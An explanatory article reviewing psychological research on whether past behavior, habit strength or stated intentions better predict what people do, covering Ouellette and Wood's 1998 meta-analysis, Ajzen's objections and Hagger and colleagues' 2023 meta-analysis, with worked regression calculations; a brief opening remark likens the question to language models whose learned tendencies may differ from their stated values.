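# Habit, past behavior and stated intentions: which predicts what people do, and whether trained AI systems are similar

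## What are habits and stated intentions, and how are their predictions compared?

Psychologists can try to predict what someone will do by asking what the person intends or how often the person has done it before. The two predictions usually agree, but not always. For example, a commuter whose firm has just moved across town may get into her car on Monday meaning to drive to the new building, start thinking about something else, and arrive at the old one. Her past trips predicted her destination better than her intention did, even though the intention was sincere and recent.

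Social psychologists have argued for decades about how common such cases are, and about whether past behavior helps explain later behavior or only predicts it. A similar question arises for language models, because the tendencies they learn in training may not match the values they state when asked.

### Habits, frequent acts and stable contexts

In everyday speech, a habit is roughly anything a person does regularly. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, for a learned link between a context and a response that lets the context prompt the response without a fresh decision. *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?* (Gardner, Rebar and colleagues, 2024) adds that the context triggers an impulse, which leads to action only if no competing impulse is stronger. A person can therefore have a habit and not act on it. For example, someone with a phone-checking habit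 feels an impulse to reach for her phone when she hears a notification, but if she is trying to use it less, a stronger impulse may stop her.

An action that a habit produces is a habitual behavior. Gardner and colleagues separate habit from habitual behavior partly to avoid circularity. Psychologists have often defined habit as a tendency to act, and under that definition, saying that habit predicts behavior means only that people who tend to do something will tend to do it. Ouellette and Wood (1998), who pooled 64 earlier studies in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, also define habit as a tendency. But they add that the tendency is tied to a stable setting and that practice makes the response automatic, and both claims could turn out false.

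A single act can also be partly habitual. In an example from Gardner and colleagues, a person may decide to take a shower and then wash automatically, or may step into the shower automatically on waking and then wash with full attention. The habit of starting an act is the one that matters for predicting whether the act happens at all.

Past behavior means how often a person has done the act before, usually by the person's own report. A high count does not establish a habit. Ouellette and Wood give the example of a woman who calls herself a frequent blood donor. She can give blood only a few times a year, the circumstances differ each time, and each donation probably takes a decision. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, also point out that a driver who never wears a seat belt scores zero for seat-belt use but may have a strong habit of driving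 without one. *Predicting fruit consumption* measured habit and previous behavior separately and gives some evidence that the two differ in practice. Previous behavior was the more direct predictor of how much fruit people later ate, and most of the effect of habit strength operated through previous behavior.

A context is stable when the features that support the act stay the same from one occasion to the next, even if superficial details vary. In Ouellette and Wood's account, a context becomes unstable when a change brings in new goals or interrupts the smooth start of a practiced response. Their example is an office vending machine that has run out of donuts. The person can't have the usual breakfast, has to think, and may end up going to a café for a healthier meal. The commuter has trouble because her context has hardly changed, since the car and the first few miles are the same and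 only the destination is new.

A stated intention is a person's answer when asked whether they intend or plan to do something. Researchers have only this answer, which may not accurately describe what guides the person's behavior. Ouellette and Wood suggest that with practice, people come to frame their intentions in general terms ("get to work") and lose easy access to the specific ones (which exit to take).

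### From attitude to intention to act

The main theories of intention were a response to evidence that people's attitudes predict their actions poorly. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed studies that compared the two and reported that the correlations were rarely above .30. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from 1 (they rise and fall in perfect step) through 0 (they have no linear relation) to −1 (one falls in perfect step as the other rises). Wicker doubted that stable attitudes existed.

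Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen replied that researchers had been asking about the wrong attitudes. To predict whether someone will enroll in a course at the local college next term, it is better to ask what she thinks of doing that than what she thinks of education in general. Ajzen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight studies that varied only how closely the question matched the act. Attitudes toward the specific act correlated .54 with doing it, compared with .13 for general attitudes.

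In their 1975 theory of reasoned action, a person's attitude toward doing something and her sense of whether people who matter to her want her to do it (the "subjective norm") together form an intention, which leads to the act. Ajzen later added perceived control, meaning how far people think they are able to do the thing, because someone can favor an act and have everyone's approval but still lack the skill or opportunity. The expanded version is called the theory of planned behavior. Ajzen's *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire* traces attitude to beliefs about consequences, the subjective norm to beliefs about other people's expectations, and perceived control to beliefs about what might help or hinder the act.

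Perceived control also predicts behavior directly, as a stand-in for actual control, which is hard to measure. On average it explains only about an additional 2 percent of the variance in behavior, but the figure depends on the behavior. Ajzen and colleagues report 1 percent for attending an exercise class and 12 percent for smoking, in a sample of smokers who felt they had little control over it.

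An action can be "reasoned" in the theory's sense even if the person does not think it through every time. Once people have formed an attitude or an intention, it can come to mind automatically and guide the act without any review of the beliefs behind it. Showing that people act without thinking therefore does not refute the theory. The theory treats past behavior as a background factor: having done something teaches people what it is like, which changes their beliefs and so their intentions. If past behavior affects action only in this way, it should add little or nothing to a prediction that already includes intention and perceived control. Evidence that it adds more would count against the theory.

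Intentions predict behavior fairly well. Ajzen and colleagues list average correlations from .45 to .62 across many kinds of behavior, and .53 overall in an analysis that combined several earlier ones. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so .53 corresponds to about 28 percent, which leaves much of the variance unexplained. People who do not intend to exercise, use condoms or go for cancer screening rarely do so, but between 26 and 57 percent of those who intend to do these things don't do them.

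### Triandis's proposal and Ajzen's objection

In 1977 the psychologist Harry Triandis proposed instead that the probability of an act depends on intention, on conditions that make the act easier, and on habit, which he equated with the number of times the person had done the act before. In his theory, control over an act passes from intention to habit as someone repeats it. For example, a driver new to a route decides what to do at each junction, but after a year, seeing the junction is enough to prompt the turn. Past behavior should then predict later behavior directly, whatever the person now says she intends, and most strongly for well-practiced acts.

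This view conflicts with the theory of planned behavior, in which repetition affects behavior through people's beliefs and intentions. Bamberg and Schmidt (2003) treated the two theories as rival explanations of why students drive. *Habit Formation to Enhance Implementation of Evidence-based Practice*, a 2026 paper on health professionals' routines, still describes control shifting gradually from deliberate decisions to cues in the environment.

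Ajzen objected in 1987 that adding past behavior to a causal theory "serves no useful purpose". In his example, saying that a colleague is always on time because he is punctual explains nothing, since being punctual means being on time. Similarly, saying that people exercise this month because they exercised last month doesn't explain why they exercised last month. Whatever caused the earlier behavior, such as a favorable attitude or a gym next door, may still be present.

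Ouellette and Wood accept that this persuaded many psychologists, and say that it kept past behavior out of much of the research. They reply that psychologists don't predict behavior well enough to dismiss one of their strongest predictors as noise, and that anyone who wants to help people change a routine has to know what keeps it going. They also try to supply the explanation that Ajzen found missing, by proposing that past behavior affects later behavior in two ways. When people have practiced an act in a stable context, they repeat it automatically, and how often they did it in the past indicates how strong the habit is. When the act is rare or the context changes, people have to decide what to do, and past behavior matters only by shaping the intention they form.

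Ajzen seems to have been right that past behavior does not explain later behavior, but it can still help predict it. A thermometer reading does not explain a fever either, but a doctor who sees a high one looks for the cause. By 2021, Ajzen and colleagues accepted that past behavior often predicts later behavior beyond what intention and the theory's other components can account for. They still denied that this proves habit is responsible. They argued that showing this requires a measure of habit that does not depend on the frequency of behavior, which psychologists had been working to develop since at least 2003.

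### How researchers compare the two predictors

Most of the evidence comes from studies with one design. In the typical study that Ouellette and Wood collected, participants aged about 17 to 25 filled in a questionnaire. It asked how often they had done something over a recent period, with answers from "never" to "every day", and whether they intended or planned to do it in the coming period. The recent period ranged from two weeks to a year across studies. Other questions covered other parts of the theory, such as how good or bad the act would be and how difficult. In 94 percent of the studies, participants answered all the questions in one sitting. Usually 7 or 14 days later, the researchers measured what the participants had done, often by asking them.

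The short gap makes intentions better predictors because they have little time to change. Ajzen and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which intentions correlated .60 with behavior one month later but only .12 with behavior after a year. The short gap probably makes past behavior a better predictor too, since people's circumstances seldom change much in two weeks.

Past behavior and intention overlap, since people who exercise a lot tend to say they will continue, so comparing each one's correlation with later behavior is not enough. Researchers therefore calculate a standardized coefficient for each predictor, which measures on a common scale how strongly it is associated with later behavior when the other predictors are held constant. The coefficient for past behavior in effect indicates whether, among people with equally strong intentions, those who did the act more often before also do it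 more often afterwards.

With two predictors, the standardized regression coefficients depend only on three correlations. Let *a* be the correlation between past and later behavior, *b* the correlation between intention and later behavior, and *c* the correlation between past behavior and intention. The coefficient for past behavior is (*a* − *bc*) / (1 − *c*²), and the coefficient for intention is (*b* − *ac*) / (1 − *c*²). For example, if *a* is .60 and *b* and *c* are both .50 (invented figures), the coefficient is .47 for past behavior and .27 for intention. Someone one standard deviation above average in past behavior would then be predicted to score .47 standard deviations higher in later behavior than someone with average past behavior and the same intention. If past behavior and intention were uncorrelated, each coefficient would equal that predictor's correlation with later behavior.

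None of this shows what causes the behavior. A coefficient for past behavior can reflect a habit or anything else the questionnaire left out that lasts from one month to the next.

Ajzen and colleagues describe two exercise studies that used this method. Norman and Smith (1995) gave students questionnaires six months apart. Attitude, perceived pressure, perceived control and intention together accounted for 41 percent of the variance in later exercise, and adding past exercise raised this to 54 percent. In Triandis's theory, habit explains this kind of increase. Courneya and McAuley (1994) found that how much past behavior adds depends partly on how researchers ask about intention. Past and later activity correlated .62 over four weeks. The correlation fell only to .55 when they controlled for how likely people thought they were to exercise, but it fell to .34 when they controlled for the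 number of times people intended to exercise, a scale that matched the measure of behavior. So some of the apparent effect of past behavior comes from measuring intention and behavior on different scales, though .34 is still well above zero.

Single studies like these are small and their results vary a lot, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise studies. Ouellette and Wood put each correlation through a standard transformation, weighted it by the number of participants minus three, took the average and converted it back. For example, a correlation of .60 from 103 people and one of .30 from 23 people average about .56 with this method, compared with .45 if both count equally. An average can also hide important differences between behaviors. Pooling seat-belt use with blood donation may give a figure that fits neither, so Ouellette and Wood also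 sorted their studies by how often people have the chance to do the act and how stable its setting is.

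## What did Ouellette and Wood find in 1998?

Across all the studies Ouellette and Wood pooled, stated intention correlated .54 with later behavior, and past behavior only .39. This contradicts what they remark psychology students learn early in graduate school, that past behavior is the best predictor of future behavior. Past behavior was the better predictor only for acts that people can do daily or weekly in a stable context, such as wearing a seat belt or going to class. For acts that come up once or twice a year in changing circumstances, such as giving blood or getting a flu shot, intention was a much better predictor.

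### How they chose and sorted the studies

Ouellette and Wood included studies that appeared before 1995, measured attitudes, and used the frequency of past behavior to predict intentions or later behavior. They required attitude measures so they could separate the effect of having done something from the effect of liking it. They excluded the few studies that measured attitudes toward one thing and behavior toward another (a healthy diet and exercise, for example). They also excluded studies in which researchers had tried to change people's behavior before taking all the measurements. That left 64 independent studies from 60 reports.

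Many of the 64 studies measured intentions but not later behavior, so fewer of them provide evidence on the main question. Thirty-three results linked past behavior to intention, but only 16 linked past behavior to later behavior, and 19 linked intention to later behavior. The analysis behind the paper's main conclusion used 14 results.

Ouellette and an undergraduate who did not know the purpose of the research rated each study on about a dozen features before anyone calculated the results. The argument depends on two of these features: whether a typical person has the chance to do the act at least once a week or only once or twice a year, and whether the setting is stable. Two more students, who did not know the hypotheses, rated these two features again. They agreed with each other on 86 percent of judgments and with the original ratings on 77 and 85 percent, and the raters settled the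 differences by discussion. At that rate, two or three of the 14 studies in the main analysis may have been open to dispute.

The raters judged whether each act lends itself to habit, so they would have classified churchgoing the same way for a student who had attended every Sunday since childhood and one who had started a month earlier. Ouellette and Wood inferred habit from the kind of act and how often people did it. They did not separately measure whether a given person had the habit.

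The two ratings mostly agreed. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was .76. Ouellette and Wood therefore combined the ratings to sort the studies into a stable and an unstable group, and dropped the few studies with mixed ratings, usually about four per analysis. In the main analysis, the stable group covered going to class or church, wearing a seat belt, drinking milk, exercising and eating fast food. The unstable group covered blood donation, voting, flu shots and mammograms.

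Ouellette and Wood expected past behavior to predict later behavior directly in the stable group, and mainly through intention in the unstable group. They were less sure how well intention would predict behavior in each group. It might predict equally well in both, since deliberate reasoning does not obviously depend on how often an act comes up, or it might predict better in the unstable group, where no habit competes with it.

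### What the simple correlations show

Before using the split, Ouellette and Wood checked whether past behavior adds anything to a prediction that already includes intention. Thirteen studies had reported a suitable regression, and past behavior was a significant predictor in 11 of them. They set aside three more studies in which it was significant for one behavior but not for another. Past behavior was also significant in all six studies that controlled for intention and perceived control, and in all four studies (1,265 participants in total) that controlled for intention, attitude and subjective norm.

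These counts are fairly good evidence that the link remains after the controls, but its size is hard to estimate from them. Ouellette and Wood converted the 11 out of 13 into an estimated correlation of .21, and the two unanimous sets into estimates of .88 and .85. The two higher values are hard to believe when the raw correlation between past and later behavior averaged .39. They probably reflect how the method handles a few studies that all agree.

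When Ouellette and Wood sorted the studies by context, past behavior correlated much more strongly with later behavior in stable contexts (.59) than in unstable ones (.27), while the correlation for intention was about the same in both (.52 and .55). Taken alone, these correlations suggest that intentions guide everyday acts about as well as rare ones.

### Removing the overlap

These correlations still include the overlap between past behavior and intention. To remove it, Ouellette and Wood fitted a path model that estimated a standardized coefficient for each predictor and allowed past behavior to affect intention. They used the studies with all three necessary correlations and pooled the correlations separately for each group.

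| | Stable contexts (8 studies) | Unstable contexts (6 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Past behavior with later behavior (*a*) | .64 | .37 |
| Intention with later behavior (*b*) | .59 | .67 |
| Past behavior with intention (*c*) | .70 | .40 |
| Coefficient for past behavior | .45 | .12 |
| Coefficient for intention | .27 | .62 |

The coefficients can be calculated from the three correlations with the formulas given earlier, (*a* − *bc*) / (1 − *c*²) for past behavior and (*b* − *ac*) / (1 − *c*²) for intention. In stable contexts, the coefficient for past behavior is (.64 − .59 × .70) / (1 − .70²) = .227 / .51 = .45. The coefficient for intention is (.59 − .64 × .70) / .51 = .142 / .51 = .28. The published figure for intention is .27, and the difference comes from rounding in the correlations.

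In unstable contexts, the coefficient for past behavior is (.37 − .268) / .84 = .12, and the coefficient for intention is (.67 − .148) / .84 = .62.

In stable contexts the two raw correlations, .64 and .59, are close, but the coefficients are further apart because the predictors overlap. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the gap between the coefficients equals the gap between the raw correlations divided by 1 − *c*. In stable contexts that is .05 / .30, or about .17, more than three times the raw gap. In unstable contexts it is .30 / .60, or .50.

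A strong overlap between intention and past behavior therefore magnifies small differences in how well they predict later behavior, including differences due to chance. If intention had correlated .64 with later behavior in the stable group instead of .59, the two coefficients would have been equal. A similarly small change would not have made them equal in the unstable group, where intention was already the much stronger predictor before any adjustment.

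The same correlations also show how much each predictor adds to the other. In stable contexts, past behavior alone accounts for 41 percent of the variance in later behavior, intention alone for 35 percent, and the two together for 45 percent. Past behavior therefore adds about 10 percentage points to intention, and intention adds about 4 to past behavior. In unstable contexts, intention alone accounts for 45 percent, and adding past behavior raises this only to 46. So the two measures are nearly interchangeable for everyday acts such as attending class, but for rare acts past behavior adds little once intention is known.

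The model also divides the correlation between past and later behavior into a direct part and a part that runs through intention, which is *c* multiplied by intention's coefficient. In stable contexts, the direct part is .45 and the part through intention is .70 × .27 = .19. In unstable contexts, the direct part is .12 and the part through intention is .40 × .62 = .25.

This pattern matches Ouellette and Wood's prediction, but the model assumes the causal order they proposed. In all but one of the studies behind it, participants reported their past behavior and their intentions at the same time. The correlation between the two answers can't show whether the behavior shaped the intention. It also varied with the wording and order of the questions.

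Ouellette and Wood found that intention remained a significant predictor in the stable group, so intentions can matter even where people have habits. They point out that a New Year's resolution can override a habit, at least for a while.

### How much weight the coefficients can bear

The studies within each group disagreed with one another. Ouellette and Wood tested this with a statistic that should be near 21 for the stable group and 15 for the unstable group if all the studies in a group were estimating the same correlations. The values were 146 and 518, respectively. They say the variation is unsurprising, since the split was crude and some acts in the stable group probably become more automatic than others. That seems right, but it means that .45 and .62 are averages over acts that may differ considerably, such as drinking milk and exercising, which are in the same group.

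The variation between studies also means that the reported margins of error are too narrow. In the stable group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from .39 to .51 for past behavior and from .20 to .34 for intention. These intervals are so narrow that they appear to reflect only the number of participants, not the disagreement among the eight studies. The test of the difference between the two coefficients gave a *z* of 2.82, which the paper reports as *p* < .001. A *z* of that size corresponds to a *p* of about .005, and allowing for the disagreement between studies would raise it further. In the unstable group, where intention had the larger coefficient, the *z* was 17.15, so wider margins of error would matter much less there.

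Another weakness is that the typical study asked only one question about past behavior and one about intention. Answers to a single question contain random error, which lowers their correlation with everything else. Suppose, for illustration, that only 80 percent of the variation in answers about intention was real and that the question about past behavior had no error. Intention's true correlation with later behavior in the stable group would then be .59 / √.80 = .66, which is higher than past behavior's .64. But the question about past behavior has error too. Studies that asked more than one question about it found an average correlation of .45 with later behavior, compared with .38 for those that asked only one, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

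Past behavior may also look like a stronger predictor than it is, because the question about it matches the later question about behavior more closely than a question about plans does. Courneya and McAuley's exercise study suggests that such mismatches can account for a good part of the apparent effect of past behavior.

Ouellette and Wood mention the similarity of the two behavior measures as a possible artifact, but the checks they report concern timing and the wording of questions about intention. Researchers measured later behavior after an average of 80 days in the unstable group, compared with 50 to 56 days in the stable group. A longer wait should weaken intention as a predictor, so it can't explain why intention did better in the unstable group. In both groups, about two thirds of the studies asked what people intended to do and a third asked what they expected to do.

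Their check on reliability is less convincing. If past behavior were poorly measured in the unstable group, its correlations with everything should be lower there. They reply that its correlation with the subjective norm was not lower (.23, compared with .07 in the stable group). But its correlations with later behavior, intention and attitude were all lower in the unstable group (.37, .40 and .24, compared with .64, .70 and .39). Poor measurement would produce those three differences. Past behavior is also plausibly harder to measure well when the act is rare. Two people who have each had one mammogram in the past two years get the same score, even if one goes whenever her doctor suggests it and the other went once by chance.

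### Ouellette's study of television and recycling

Ouellette and Wood also report a study from Ouellette's 1996 dissertation, which compared different people doing the same act, whereas the meta-analysis compared different acts. Ouellette gave 141 students at Texas A&M University a questionnaire about watching television and recycling. They estimated how many times they had done each activity in each of the previous six months, rated how likely they were to do it in future, and answered the usual questions about attitude, norms and control. Three weeks later, interviewers phoned them for what seemed to be an unrelated survey and asked how often they had watched television and recycled since the questionnaire.

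Students can watch television and recycle every week, so both would have counted as high-opportunity acts in the meta-analysis. To measure how stable the context was, Ouellette asked the students to list anything they always did before each activity. She put those who listed at least two things in the stable-context group and those who listed nothing in the unstable-context group. The stable and unstable groups had 33 and 39 students for television, and 9 and 90 for recycling.

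When she estimated the effects of past behavior and intention together, only past behavior significantly predicted both acts in stable contexts, and only intention did in unstable ones. Ouellette and Wood describe the results as strong support for their theory, but the underlying correlations make it look weaker.

The recycling result depends on nine students, whose past and later recycling correlated .96, compared with .12 among the students in the unstable group. That difference is too large to dismiss as ordinary sampling error, but in a group of nine, one or two students who recycle far more than the rest can produce a correlation of .96 by themselves. In a fuller model, Ouellette estimated five coefficients and a constant from the same nine students.

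In the television groups, which are larger, past viewing correlated with later viewing about equally in stable contexts (.59) and unstable ones (.56). Intention correlated less strongly with later viewing in stable contexts (.46) than in unstable ones (.63), and also less strongly with past viewing (.36 compared with .62). With these correlations, the two-predictor regression formula gives coefficients of .49 for past behavior and .28 for intention in stable contexts, and .28 for past behavior and .46 for intention in unstable ones.

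The stable-context coefficients in the television data are close to those in the meta-analysis, but for different reasons. In the meta-analysis, past behavior on its own predicted much better in stable contexts, and it overlapped more with intention there. In the television data, it predicted about equally well in both contexts and overlapped less with intention in the stable one, though with groups this small the reversal in the overlap may be chance. Past viewing was not a noticeably better predictor for students with a fixed routine before watching television than for those without one, although that is the first difference to look for if the routine had made their viewing habitual.

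Ouellette also used the study to test two other explanations for the effect of past behavior. One was that people who do something often come to see themselves as the kind of person who does it, and this self-image guides their later behavior. The other was that doing something often makes people's attitudes come to mind more easily, which she measured by timing how fast they rated their attitudes on a computer. Rating speed predicted nothing, and past behavior remained a significant predictor in stable contexts after she controlled for both self-image and rating speed.

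The results for intention were less clear in this fuller model. In unstable contexts, the students' view of themselves as regular viewers predicted their television watching, but their intentions did not. In stable contexts, intention just missed significance as a predictor of television watching (*p* = .08), and its unstandardized coefficient was larger than in unstable contexts (1.56 compared with 0.90). Intention also just missed significance for recycling in unstable contexts (*p* = .07), where it was expected to be the main influence. The television results in particular give little reason to think that intention loses its influence when the context is stable.

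### Frequency or stability?

Ouellette and Wood theorize that a habit needs both repetition and a stable context. Their meta-analysis can't separate the effects of the two, because almost every act in it that people can do often has a stable setting, and almost every rare act has an unstable one. Separating them would require studies of frequent acts in changing settings and rare acts in constant ones, but Ouellette and Wood dropped those studies.

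Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), in a larger meta-analysis, *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior*, describe the comparison group more loosely, as acts that people do less regularly, in widely varying contexts, or both. In Ouellette and Wood's path analysis, the acts in that group always met both conditions.

The two groups also differ in whether people have to arrange the act, as they don't for drinking milk or fastening a seat belt. Voting, giving blood, and getting a flu shot or a mammogram depend on an institution offering a time and a place, and missing one opportunity can mean waiting months for the next. People may form firmer intentions about acts they have to arrange, and that alone could make intention a better predictor of those acts, whatever the role of habit.

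The television data avoid part of this problem. The students all reported on the same act, and how often they watched was unrelated to how many things they always did beforehand (a correlation of −.03). Viewing frequency is therefore unlikely to explain any differences Ouellette found between her two television groups. But the test of whether the effect of past viewing depended on context was only marginal in her simpler model (*p* < .07) and reached significance only in the fuller one (*p* = .02).

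In *Habit vs. intention in the prediction of future behaviour*, Danner, Aarts and de Vries (2008) used two correlational studies to test whether intentions predict behavior less well when past behavior is frequent. Frequency alone did not weaken the prediction. When they also considered how stable the context was, they found that intentions guided later behavior if the act was infrequent or its context unstable, but not if the act was frequent and its context stable.

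## Does past behavior predict because of habit or because of something else?

Suppose two office workers say with equal conviction that they intend to cycle to work next month. One cycled most days last month, and the other hardly cycled. The studies so far suggest that the regular cyclist will usually cycle more next month. She may have a habit of cycling, but she may also have a safer route, dislike crowded trains more, or have meant her answer more firmly. Any of these would make past behavior predict later behavior among people who state the same intention.

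### Four explanations and what they predict

If past cycling predicts future cycling because of habit, a morning cue such as the sight of her bike in the hall prompts the cyclist to ride. Once researchers account for the strength of that link, the number of rides people took last month should not improve predictions of how often they will ride. According to habit theory, past behavior should also predict future behavior best for simple acts that people do often in stable contexts.

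As Ajzen's objection implies, whatever made her cycle last month may still be making her cycle now. She may enjoy it, be disciplined, or not own a car. Past cycling should then predict less when researchers control for those causes, or when the causes change. In their 2023 meta-analysis, Hagger and colleagues cite evidence that personality accounts for part of the effect of past behavior. Lasting causes are hard to separate from habit because both should make the effect larger in stable contexts. When the cues stay the same, the distance, cost and company usually do too. The difference Ouellette and Wood found between stable and unstable contexts therefore fits both explanations.

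Past behavior may also predict what people do because of how researchers measure intention. A single questionnaire answer reflects what a person intended that day, whereas a month of behavior reflects her intentions on many days, including days when she was tired. If she answered in an unusually energetic mood, her past behavior may be a better guide to her future intentions than her answer.

Random error in the answers has a similar effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that past behavior affects later behavior only through intention, and that people's true intentions correlate .60 with past behavior and .70 with later behavior. Past and later behavior then correlate .60 × .70 = .42, and the coefficient for past behavior would be zero if intention were measured perfectly. If only 70 percent of the variation in the answers reflects true intentions, measured intention correlates .50 with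 past behavior and .59 with later behavior. The coefficient for past behavior rises to .17, so a study would report a direct effect that doesn't exist. If so, past behavior should predict less when researchers measure intention better, as it did in Courneya and McAuley's exercise study.

Finally, studies usually measure both past and later behavior by asking the same person similar questions. Someone who counts every short bike ride, or who likes to seem healthy, will probably overstate her cycling both times. This shared error makes the two reports agree more closely than her actual behavior did. Past behavior should therefore predict less well when the later measure comes from a device or an official record.

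All four explanations can be true at once. For example, a dislike of trains may have led the cyclist to ride so often that she formed a habit.

### Ajzen's 2002 argument and the reply

Ajzen returned to the problem in a 2002 paper, *Residual Effects of Past on Later Behavior*. The residual effect is how much past behavior still predicts later behavior after researchers control for intention and perceived control.

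Ajzen started from the theory of planned behavior. Ji and Wood (2007) quote his claim that measures of intention and perceived control should account for the whole effect of earlier experience on later action. Studies regularly find that some of the effect remains unexplained, but Ajzen argued that this is not evidence of habit. As Hagger and colleagues summarize his argument, any lasting cause of the behavior could produce the remaining effect.

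*Predicting fruit consumption* takes from Ajzen's paper two conditions for concluding that past behavior predicts later behavior because of habit. Researchers must measure habit without relying on how often the person has done the act, and habit measured that way must account for the link between past and later behavior. If a habit score predicts later behavior but the coefficient for past behavior stays as large as it was without the score, something the score doesn't capture is responsible for that coefficient.

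*The reasoned action approach applied to health behavior* (Hagger, Polet and Lintunen, 2018) cites the same paper for another possibility, that people have made the same decision before. Someone who weighs the rain, the traffic and her energy each morning, and nearly always chooses the bike, will cycle consistently without having a habit. Her past behavior would predict her later behavior because she keeps reasoning the same way from similar facts.

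Habit researchers reply that Ajzen's starting point is wrong. Ji and Wood object that, in his account, repetition doesn't change how people decide. In *Changing circumstances disrupting habits*, Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005) agree with Triandis that repetition changes what controls an act. Most of the theories they review contrast an efficient process, which changes slowly and guides most behavior, with an attentive one that guides new or difficult acts. If they are right, there is no reason to expect intention and perceived control to explain everything people do.

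This is a fair reply to the theory, but it does not meet Ajzen's two conditions. Repetition may well change how people control an act, but past behavior may still predict questionnaire answers mostly for other reasons.

Other studies tested the conditions directly, with conflicting results. *Predicting fruit consumption* reports that the psychologist Bas Verplanken found that habit and past snacking each independently predicted snacking a week later, and that habit fully accounted for the effect of past snacking. These findings are hard to reconcile, because if habit fully accounted for that effect, past snacking would not independently predict later snacking. Bamberg, Ajzen and Schmidt, in *The Roles of Past Behavior, Habit, and Reasoned Action*, followed students' bus use before and after the introduction of a prepaid ticket. *Predicting fruit consumption* reports that they found no support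 for the idea that past behavior predicts later behavior because of habit.

### Three ways to measure habit strength

Ajzen's conditions require a score for habit strength, and psychologists have mainly used three kinds.

The score closest to Ouellette and Wood's theory multiplies frequency by context stability. People report how often they did something over a given period and how far the time, place and company stayed the same, and the researcher multiplies the two answers. On scales from 1 to 7, someone who snacks very often (6) in changing places (2) and someone who snacks less often (3) in steadier surroundings (4) both score 12, though their habits probably aren't equally strong. Because frequency is one of the two factors, the score can't be independent of past behavior. It also doesn't measure whether the person acts without deciding. A manager who considers every Monday whether to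 hold the ten o'clock meeting, and nearly always holds it, would score high.

Researchers can calculate this score without relying on memory. Hagger and colleagues mention a study of people with cystic fibrosis that calculated it from nebulizer data, measuring stability by how much the date and time of use varied.

Speeded choice, which Verplanken and colleagues introduced in 1994, measures habit without asking people how often they do something. The researcher describes everyday situations, such as a trip to the supermarket, and asks people to say as fast as they can how they would travel. The method assumes that the first option to come to mind is the habitual one. A person's score for car use is the number of situations in which she said "car". But people can also answer fast because they have a strong preference or no alternative, and someone with no bus service will say "car" every time.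 A high score also requires the same answer in many situations, whereas a habit ties a response to a particular context. In the 2023 meta-analysis, all but one of the 19 studies with this measure were about transport.

The most common approach by far is to ask people what doing the act is like. Verplanken and Orbell's Self-Report Habit Index has 12 statements, which people rate for how well they apply. One is "Behavior X is something I do automatically", and others are about whether the person does it frequently or whether it is typically "me". But people have to describe a process that supposedly runs without much attention. Someone who can't remember deciding to have a biscuit may conclude that she did it automatically, or she may reason that anything she does so often must be automatic. The statement about "me" may measure her view of herself more than her habits. The statement about frequency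 measures past behavior directly, which violates Ajzen's first condition.

Of the 243 studies in the meta-analysis that used a self-report scale, 129 included questions about frequency and 114 did not. The paper is unclear about whether this mattered. Its main table gives habit a coefficient of .298 with the frequency questions and .224 without them, but a supplementary table swaps the two coefficients, and the discussion reports no difference.

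*Predicting fruit consumption* gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers scored the same people's habits with and without questions about frequency. The full measure used six statements about eating fruit, including "I do often", "I do without thinking" and that it would take effort not to. Dropping the two about frequency and daily routine lowered habit's coefficient for fruit consumption a month later from .53 to .42, or from .20 to .16 after controlling for previous consumption. Questions about frequency therefore seem to inflate the habit score's predictive power by about a quarter, but the score still predicts consumption without them.

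The three kinds of score agree only moderately. Ten studies in the meta-analysis used two of them, and none used all three. The average correlations between pairs of scores ranged from .39 to .46, so any two scores shared roughly 15 to 21 percent of their variance. Adjusting for features of the samples and studies raised the correlations to between .49 and .70, and Hagger and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect one underlying thing. They may, but the unadjusted correlations are low enough that treating the scores as interchangeable is risky.

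### What 267 studies found

Hagger and colleagues searched for studies from 1994 through 2019 and found 267, with 107,813 participants. Just over half were about diet or physical activity, and about half used student samples. In 136 of them, researchers measured behavior again after measuring habit or intention. Only 19 measured behavior with something other than self-report, such as pedometers, electricity monitors or electronic pill dispensers.

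They estimated how well habit and intention predict later behavior together, and then added past behavior.

| | Without past behavior | With past behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for habit | .246 | .124 |
| Coefficient for intention | .317 | .215 |
| Coefficient for past behavior | | .330 |
| Reported share of variance explained | .178 | .242 |

Habit and intention both still predict behavior when past behavior is added to the model, but the coefficient for habit falls by half and the one for intention by about a third. Past behavior has the largest coefficient of the three. If past behavior predicted later behavior only because it reflects habit, and the scores measured habit well, its coefficient would be near zero, because the model already includes habit.

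In the model, the total association between past and later behavior is .488. Past behavior predicts habit with a coefficient of .485, and habit predicts later behavior with a coefficient of .124, so the indirect association through habit is .060, about 12 percent of the total. The same calculation for intention (.452 × .215) gives .097, about 20 percent. Neither the habit score nor intention accounts for the remaining .330, about 68 percent.

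The paper's text says that habit accounts for about a quarter of the total, which is twice what its table implies. The figure may come from dividing habit's coefficient by the total (.124 / .488), but that calculation leaves out the step from past behavior to habit.

A second, less important mismatch is that the coefficients in the table imply that the two models explain about 23 and 30 percent of the variance, but the reported figures are 17.8 and 24.2 percent. The coefficients match the correlations before adjustment for things such as age, sex and study quality, while the reported percentages match the adjusted correlations. With either set of correlations, past behavior adds between six and seven percentage points to the variance explained, and habit's share of the total association is 12 percent.

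These figures are all averages of very different results. Sampling error accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation among those results, so the figure for a particular behavior could be well above or below the average.

### Which results favor habit?

Some differences between groups of studies match what habit theory predicts. The coefficient for habit was .257 for acts that people can do often in stable settings and .180 for other acts, while the coefficient for intention was about the same for both (.298 and .308). Habit also predicted simple acts (.291) better than complex ones (.178). The result for simple acts is more useful, because lasting tastes or constraints wouldn't obviously matter more for simple acts. But both comparisons are about habit scores, so they don't show that habit is the reason past behavior predicts later behavior.

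Hagger and colleagues also expected habit to matter more for acts that are rewarding in themselves. Habit did predict diet (.285) better than exercise (.187). But they also classed drinking alcohol as rewarding, and there the coefficient for habit was unremarkable (.256), while the coefficient for intention was higher than for any other behavior (.460).

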